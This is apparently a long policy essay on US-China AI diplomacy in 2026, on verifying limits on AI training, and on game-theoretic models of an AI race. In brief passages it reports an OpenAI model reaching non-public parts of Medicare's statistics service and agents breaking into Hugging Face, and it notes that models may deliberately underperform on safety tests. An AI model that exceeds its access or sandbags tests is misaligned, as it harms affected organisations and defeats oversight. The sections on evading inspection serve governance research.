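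Trump and Xi confirmed two commitments during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes them as a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

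Neither commitment limits training. The two governments didn't agree on a compute threshold, a test that a model must pass, a right of inspection or a slower pace. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which ABC News reports separately from the AI channel in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

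The two governments may not even use the same name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) includes a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement uses only "artificial intelligence".

### How the incident channel might work

Neither government has published the rules for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

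In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to the health ministry in Beijing, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for an American cyberattack. A quick and honest message from Washington might stop them from retaliating.

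But the US government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took about ten days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no federal AI law requires developers to report such an escape. California's law does, but the report goes to a state office and can take up to 15 days to arrive. China is somewhat better placed because it has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the absence of private companies a gap in the plan.

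Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the lines existed, but Chinese officials chose not to answer or could not get permission to. A channel for AI incidents needs officials who are allowed to answer before their leaders have decided how to respond.

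### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is hard to establish whether the United States and China would agree. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the two countries' AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent Chinese department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

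Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account includes no result from an AI dialogue.

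On 24 November an opinion article, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the dialogue as "set for November". By early December there seemed to be no public report that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue, but more probably the round was delayed. In any case, the dialogue has produced no published text, no shared definition of an incident and no date for another round.

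Bessent did announce one new agreement the day after the summit. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, but the Chinese account doesn't mention the new one. "Major" is also undefined, so a commander could argue that a swarm of small drones doesn't count.

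BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase isn't in the Chinese account either, and nobody seems to have published what the guardrails are, so it is safer to treat the phrase as a description of the summit's mood than as a commitment.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Who published it |
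|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of concerns | Each side, separately |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussion of a possible dialogue | No formal agreement |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | The United States only |

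### What China proposes

China's main statement on the subject is its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through data centres and clean power, open-source software, better data, and help for developing countries. A section on safety calls for a widely accepted framework for managing risks, with systems for testing models, rules graded by level of risk, and a way to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. The plan gives the UN the central role. It sets no compute threshold or limit on the pace of development.

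At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a pitch to developing countries to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. It could one day host common safety tests, but it competes with the American-led groups and was not designed to restrict anyone's AI training.

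Chinese officials speak about loss of control more readily than Trump does. In September Xi told him that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI (李 and 颜, 2026, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*). On 8 December Mao Ning called for timely improvements to the measures against loss of control, and for regulators to judge precisely how strict to be (每经网, 2026, *外交部：人工智能的发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*). Documents for a domestic audience also raise the issue, including a safety framework that Chinese regulators endorsed in September 2025, which lists loss of human control among the risks of AI.

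None of this is support for a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Both had an obvious reason to be hostile, because the essay also asked the United States to keep the best chips from China and slow its progress.

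For China, American export controls are probably the largest obstacle to an agreement. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for the Washington summit. Pakistan, a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem in their competition over AI. The United States tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so that view is unlikely to have softened.

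The most detailed Chinese agenda for the dialogue comes from 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by an account linked to the state broadcaster. It cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November. The article suggests three topics:

- common categories and grades of risk, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
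- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report
- a wider framework for AI governance in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice

Bessent's agenda overlaps with this list more than one might expect. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to the Reuters report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both lists include incident reports. Testing methods and grades of risk are also related, because officials can't agree on how to grade a danger if they measure it differently. Neither list includes a limit on training.

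### The different views in Washington

Trump's public position on AI doesn't match his government's diplomacy. By the morning he said he wanted to leave AI alone, his Treasury secretary had already proposed an incident channel. Trump agreed to the channel that week, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent favours cooperation on accidents and competition on everything else. He told CNBC after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Bessent sees the two positions as compatible, and they may be, since a government can warn a rival about an escaped model and still try to build a better one. Limits on training would create a conflict, because each side would have to give up some of the progress it is counting on for its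 defence.

Other parts of the government are more hostile. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI in a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the charge groundless. The Treasury and the Commerce Department have also differed in public over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down in November and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

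The leading companies are split too. Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for shared reporting of incidents, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. The heads of Meta and Nvidia have opposed a slowdown.

California might be able to cooperate with China without the White House. According to the Chinese account, state senator Jerry McNerney said California could try cooperation first and build trust while the federal government moves slowly. American states can't make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for a binding agreement with a foreign power. But California already has a definition of a critical safety incident and a form of reporting, and Chinese regulators could adopt something similar without signing an agreement. Agreeing on which incidents matter would be a real gain.

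### Why the two sides would want different limits

Even if both governments wanted a slowdown, they would still have to agree on its form, and the form would determine which country stayed ahead. The following figures are only an illustration and use the average American lead of seven months.

If both countries halved their speed, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level, and the United States would keep its lead throughout. If both accepted a ceiling at the current American level, China would reach it in seven months and the lead would disappear. The United States should therefore prefer an equal slowdown, and China should prefer a common ceiling. Amodei's plan, which combines slower progress for everyone with continued chip controls on China, is close to the best outcome for the United States, which helps explain why Beijing dislikes it.

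A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the loser will refuse terms that leave it behind. Trump's repeated claim that the leading nation "wins" fits this view. If a government instead fears losing control of a very capable model, whoever builds it, it has a reason to accept slightly unfair terms, because having no agreement would be worse for both countries. Xi's statements sound more like this, but so far he has given up nothing to back them.

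China has one reason to find limits on frontier training less painful than the United States would. It is concentrating on getting cheap, open models into wide use at home and abroad, and a factory in Guangdong can use a year-old model. A limit on the largest training runs would affect more of what American companies sell. Restrictions on open-weight models would affect China more, and it would probably resist them hardest. It could cite Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who told the Security Council that the safeguards of closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use those models to defend against the July attack, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

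### Small steps, or talks instead of commitments

Defenders of the present talks see them as a first step toward wider cooperation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel could become the first US-China mechanism for managing AI crises, and that it requires only an admission of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, values the working-level contacts because they might outlast the friendship between the two leaders. That friendship is a weak foundation for the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in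 January 2029.

A sceptic would say the talks let both governments look responsible while they race. Harjani expects that "little will change" in the competition. There is some support for his view in the record, because the steps have not built on one another. The Geneva talks led to no second round, the governments started again two years later under a different ministry, and there is no public record of the round they promised for November.

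Still, the talks have not replaced any other commitment, because neither government has offered the other a limit on training. The danger is that a government under pressure to regulate can use the talks as a reason to wait. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the opinion article for 财新网, wants to prevent this by moving the talks quickly from incidents to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks the main obstacle is an idea that has become American policy.

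The first premise of the impossibility argument is right about joint limits on training under the governments now in office. It is wrong about coordination in general, since the same governments have agreed to exchange warnings and may agree on how to test models. No one knows whether they would go further after a serious accident. The Cuban missile crisis made a nuclear test ban possible, but an AI accident that each side blamed on the other could just as easily end the talks.

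Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of a reportable incident, with named officials on each side and a date for a practice alert, would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control. To write that definition, the two governments would have to decide which of their own failures they are willing to disclose.

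## Whether violations could be detected

The second premise of the impossibility argument is that nobody could detect breaches of a limit on training. Its main support is that a data centre training a forbidden model can use the same chips as one running models for customers, and look the same from outside. The premise is largely right about small hidden clusters but mostly wrong about large ones.

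Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take, for example, 100 times as long. The inspected government has to take part, but the checks should work even if it lies.

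Inspectors would have to establish five things:

- where the declared chips are
- what those chips are doing
- whether anyone has undeclared chips
- whether the model that passed a safety test is the one in use
- whether banned research is under way

### Where the declared chips are

The simplest method is a registry. Every owner reports its AI chips and their locations, and each sale changes the entry. Inspectors visit the sites, pick chips at random and compare their identifiers with the list. Cameras, seals and jointly monitored exits make it hard to remove a chip unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set most of this up in less than a year. New chips are easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make them, but millions of older ones are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them.

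Inspectors don't have to count everything. If a fraction p of the registered chips is missing and they check k chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a government secretly removed 16,000 chips from its declared sites, a random check of 3,200 chips worldwide would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. The removed chips would make up only 0.08% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, an Epoch AI count used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of enforcement. The government could try to move chips around before inspectors arrived, so cameras matter as much as visits.

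A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timings from several servers give a rough position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

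The weak point of a location check is the chip's key, because someone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand an attack by a government laboratory. Scher and Thiergart expected location checks to take two to four years to develop.

### What the declared chips are doing

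Inspectors could read the code that runs on the chips. This needs no new technology, but it exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, so most research is on alternatives.

One substitute is to repeat part of the work. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run. For each stretch, a data centre that both sides trust repeats the training from one snapshot and checks that the result matches the next. The inspectors learn only whether the record is accurate. They then subtract all the verified work from the total that the site's chips could have done. If too little is left for a forbidden run, the site passes.

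The leftover computation can be large. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10^25. A developer who only pretended to repeat them would have 5 × 10^24 FLOP to spare, five times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. This kind of accounting therefore works much better for enforcing a high limit than a low one. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to five years to develop, and one of the hardest parts is building a data centre that rival governments both trust.

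Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would work like this:

1. The gateway sits on every cable to the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden signals and evens out the timing.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
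3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the computation.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of what the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that they get only hashes. By the same formula as for missing chips, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had falsified 0.1% of its records.

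Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They point out that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A harder problem is that a model's answers vary slightly even when no one is cheating, and a cheater could hide data in this variation to get it out. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway also has another limit, which is that it makes it hard to get the result of forbidden training out of the building but doesn't prevent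 the training itself.

Inspectors could look for training from outside the machines by measuring power use, but a power meter on its own would produce both false alarms and misses. Training alternates between calculation and communication, so its power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognising that pattern on five loads that were not training, and all five scored as training. A real training run whose chips worked out of step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 out of 1 on two of the three methods.

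Measurements closer to the chip contain more information, and researchers have begun testing them against deliberate disguise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses chips' built-in sensors and covers 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries four kinds of disguise, and one of its tests checks whether a detector that has seen only three of them can recognise the fourth. This is the right test because a government would invent disguises that no researcher had published. But the evidence still comes from small experiments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which looks for training hidden inside workloads declared as serving customers, measured only one type of chip, Nvidia's H200.

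Scher and Thiergart suggest combining the two approaches. An inspector would read the code once while measuring the chips, and afterwards only check that the measurements stayed the same.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A site could divide its chips into pods of 128, for example, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside. The slow links could still carry answers to customers. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, a pod sends out only about 1 megabyte per second. Pods training a 100-billion-parameter model together would normally have to exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections every few seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, a single exchange would take more than two days. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would be enough.

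This works only for large training runs. At 40% utilisation, one pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months without communicating with any other pod.

The most ambitious proposal is a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations or compare its memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought a version for existing chips might take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and install. Ansari, who reviewed 20 hardware methods, is less optimistic and cites 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into chips, then four more years before such chips are widespread. As of April 2026, the leading designs had not been built.

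Ansari argues that these devices don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat one chip, but doing it thousands of times would be implausibly expensive and would leave traces for inspectors to find. A hidden weakness added at the factory is more worrying, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem of declared chips can be solved even without such devices. If inspectors can't establish what a site's chips are being used for, they can have the site's power cut and check that it stays off. This last resort is reliable, but it would be costly for a company with customers, and the company's government might well refuse to allow it.

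### How big a hidden run would be

How easily a government could cheat outside the declared sites depends on the size of the forbidden run. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in six months, on H100s at 40% utilisation:

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 182.5 × 86,400) ≈ 16,000 chips

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would need a hundredth of that. Estimates of the power each chip needs, including its share of other equipment, range from about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts.

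| | 10^26 FLOP in six months | 10^24 FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 16,000 | 160 |
| Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | About $500 million | About $5 million |
| Power | 16 to 24 megawatts | 0.16 to 0.24 megawatts |
| American homes with the same demand | 15,000 to 22,000 | 150 to 220 |
| Space | A building with a large cooling plant | Two 12-metre containers |

### Whether anyone has undeclared chips

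Satellites would probably detect a site with 10,000 H100s if nobody had disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that its cooling equipment would reveal it, because the site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. An automatic classifier that they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

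Electricity records have the same problem. A constant load of 16 megawatts stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. A load of 0.2 megawatts does not stand out from those of millions of ordinary businesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several, partly because permits and company announcements are incomplete. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it may not know who is using a data centre, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

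Sales records cover more chips than satellites do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s, they could support about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Most are probably in ordinary use by small companies, but China's smuggled chips show that large numbers can go untracked.

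Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be easy to power and cool but very hard to maintain. Construction would also be visible, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. They consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

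Maintenance is a problem on land too, and it may be the best reason to doubt that a large site could stay secret. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the number in the example, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a six-month run would have about 1,400, and technicians would have to deal with many of them on site. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre also involves equipment sellers, cooling engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. They expect whistleblowers because states would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. But the 160-chip run would have perhaps 14 interruptions, and one trusted technician could handle them.

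If the registry records every new chip at the factory, the problem of hidden chips should shrink over time, because inspectors only have to find chips hidden before the registry began, and those will wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking can work at any scale because so few companies make the chips and their memory. They conclude that finding existing hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls.

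### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A government could show inspectors a harmless model and use a more dangerous one. To prevent this, a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, could compute a hash of the model's parameters and code during training, safety testing and use. If the three hashes match, the models are the same. Inspectors can check this without seeing the parameters.

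Scher and Thiergart considered the problem of confirming that a released model is the one that was tested almost solved in theory, but one to four years from being ready. Ansari reports that the H100's protected area covers only one chip at a time, whereas large models run on many. Developers also often change a model between the outside test and its release, so the rules would have to specify how much change is acceptable. Inspectors can already run a cruder check by putting the same questions to the public version and comparing its performance with that of the model they tested, but this doesn't cover models that a developer keeps to itself.

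None of this helps if the test is poor. Evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, a developer may deliberately make the model do badly, or the model may deliberately underperform. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### Whether banned research is under way

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft. It also cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 needed no more computing capacity than 8 H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep a cluster twice that size undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

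However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so researchers need bigger runs to find out which ones still work. Inspectors could check the training methods used at declared sites for anything unfamiliar. A secret laboratory that tested its discovery on a large declared cluster would then reveal its work to them.

Researchers are easier to watch than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer informants asylum for their families, or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, resident auditors could work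 alongside software that reads all the research code and reports only suspected breaches.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess also assumes that research needs people. If AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips and a stolen or downloaded model, but few employees who might report it. AI already helps to build its successors, so secret projects will probably need fewer people by the time any treaty is ready.

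### Inspection without giving away secrets

Trager and colleagues left inspections to national regulators partly to protect companies' secrets, but rival governments would want to send their own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of a developer's code, in a world that needs such inspections, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. A government might refuse inspection to protect its secrets even if it had not violated the standards.

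Most of the proposed remedies, such as the hashes and the trusted data centre, give the inspector an answer without the information behind it. An AI system that both sides trusted could also examine a model and report only the result. Other remedies restrict the inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that a visit to one doesn't expose the other.

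All of these move the need for trust somewhere else. The trusted data centre, for instance, needs chips that neither government has tampered with, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can rule out tampering by a capable state. The main attraction of their gateway is that it avoids this problem by letting each side monitor the other's devices.

Several hardware designs would also let a regulator switch chips off remotely. Ansari expects countries that import chips to see this as a threat to their sovereignty, because a few chip-producing states would have control. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

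Scher and Thiergart stress that access can replace verification technology. Frightened governments could therefore start now by letting inspectors read code, while governments that insist on keeping their secrets will have to wait until verification devices are ready.

### Many sites and fewer chips

A violator could avoid using a large, visible site by spreading a training run over many small ones. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections constantly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If the sites average rarely enough, slow connections between them hardly delay training. Ansari reports that start-ups have used this method to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that one project synchronised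 only every 38 minutes. It is unclear how well the method works for frontier models, which are far larger.

Scher and Thiergart assume, for illustration, that splitting a training run over 20 sites might take 30% more computing power. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 21,000 H100s, or 21 sites with 1,000 each. Each site would draw 1 to 1.5 megawatts and need about as much cooling equipment as a supermarket. Satellites would be nearly useless for finding such sites, and a rule that covered only large data centres would miss them, so Scher and Thiergart want to track chips instead of buildings. A violator would still have to obtain 21,000 chips, and using more sites would mean more people knew about the run.

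Rising efficiency is harder to answer. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the older estimate that Scher and Thiergart also use. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then become much easier to train in secret:

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,300 |
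| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 200 |

After about five months, the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, and after four years it would fit into two containers. The research ban meant to slow this decline would be especially hard to check. Verification of compute limits would therefore work only for a number of years that depends on how fast algorithms improve.

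### What governments could check now

| Type of agreement | Could inspectors check it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all large sites and count their chips | Yes | Consent to inspections |
| No run above 10^26 FLOP at declared sites | Largely, if they may read code or restrict network links | Ways to protect secrets |
| No run above 10^26 FLOP anywhere | Partly, since one large site would be hard to hide | A record of chips already sold |
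| No run above 10^24 FLOP anywhere | Only at declared sites | A way to find about 160 chips |
| Use only models that have passed a safety test | Only with inspectors present | Secure hardware and better tests |
| No research into more capable AI | Partly at known companies, poorly elsewhere | A way to find very small clusters |

An agreement to host embedded evaluators would be easier to check than any of these, because the evaluators would notice if a company shut them out. The conditional treaty would also be easier to check than MIRI's draft, because it has a higher threshold and mostly concerns companies that want to sell their models and so have less reason to train them in secret.

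Estimates of how long the missing technology would take to develop are rough, and some are already two years old. Most of Scher and Thiergart's estimates, made in November 2024, were between one and five years from the start of serious work. MIRI's March 2026 summary still listed secure chips and trusted computing facilities as things to start on, so little of that work seems to have happened.

Ansari's schedule is tighter because it also has an end date. The methods built into chips depend on a few companies making nearly all the chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. If development began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments that wait for a treaty before paying for the research could easily be too late.

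## Whether states would keep an agreement

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it but can't punish anyone. The third premise of the impossibility argument is that states would cheat and other states would let them. Whether a state wants to cheat depends on what it would gain and what it expects its rival to do.

### Two games

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit training, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement or race in secret. The made-up numbers below rate each outcome, first for the United States and then for China.

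| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People who call the AI race unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

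Now suppose both governments come to believe that a frontier model developed in a hurry could escape everyone's control. If either country races, each loses 3 points because of this danger.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Neither country now gains by breaking the agreement if its rival keeps it, because racing alone brings 2 and joint restraint brings 3. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, because it gets −2 if both race and −3 if it is left behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. With these numbers, a country should keep the agreement if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to keep it. If being left behind were worth −9 instead of −3, the threshold would be about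 88%.

An agreement would hold only if both governments saw the danger. If only the United States did, China's payoffs would still be those in the first table, so it would race, and the United States would race in response.

### What the formal models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A careful country beats a racing one with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

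(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 2, and racing against a careful rival raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, then racing gains it 2, before counting any harm to both countries. If that shared harm is greater than 2, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does better to be careful as long as the other is careful too.

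In the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so on those assumptions he should regard the race as a stag hunt. A president who puts it at 1% would need to think catastrophe 99 times as bad as winning is good to reach the same conclusion.

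Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for one country being ahead. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and one that wins after pausing has none. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

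| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

A lead changes the thresholds for joining a mutual pause. A country that would win an even contest 73% of the time would join once the cost exceeded 0.4, but its rival would join only above 2.8. The country that is behind therefore has more reason to cheat. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. In its game, the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, but its risks build up. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Joint safety is better once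 the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%, but the players are still tempted in each round to take one more risk.

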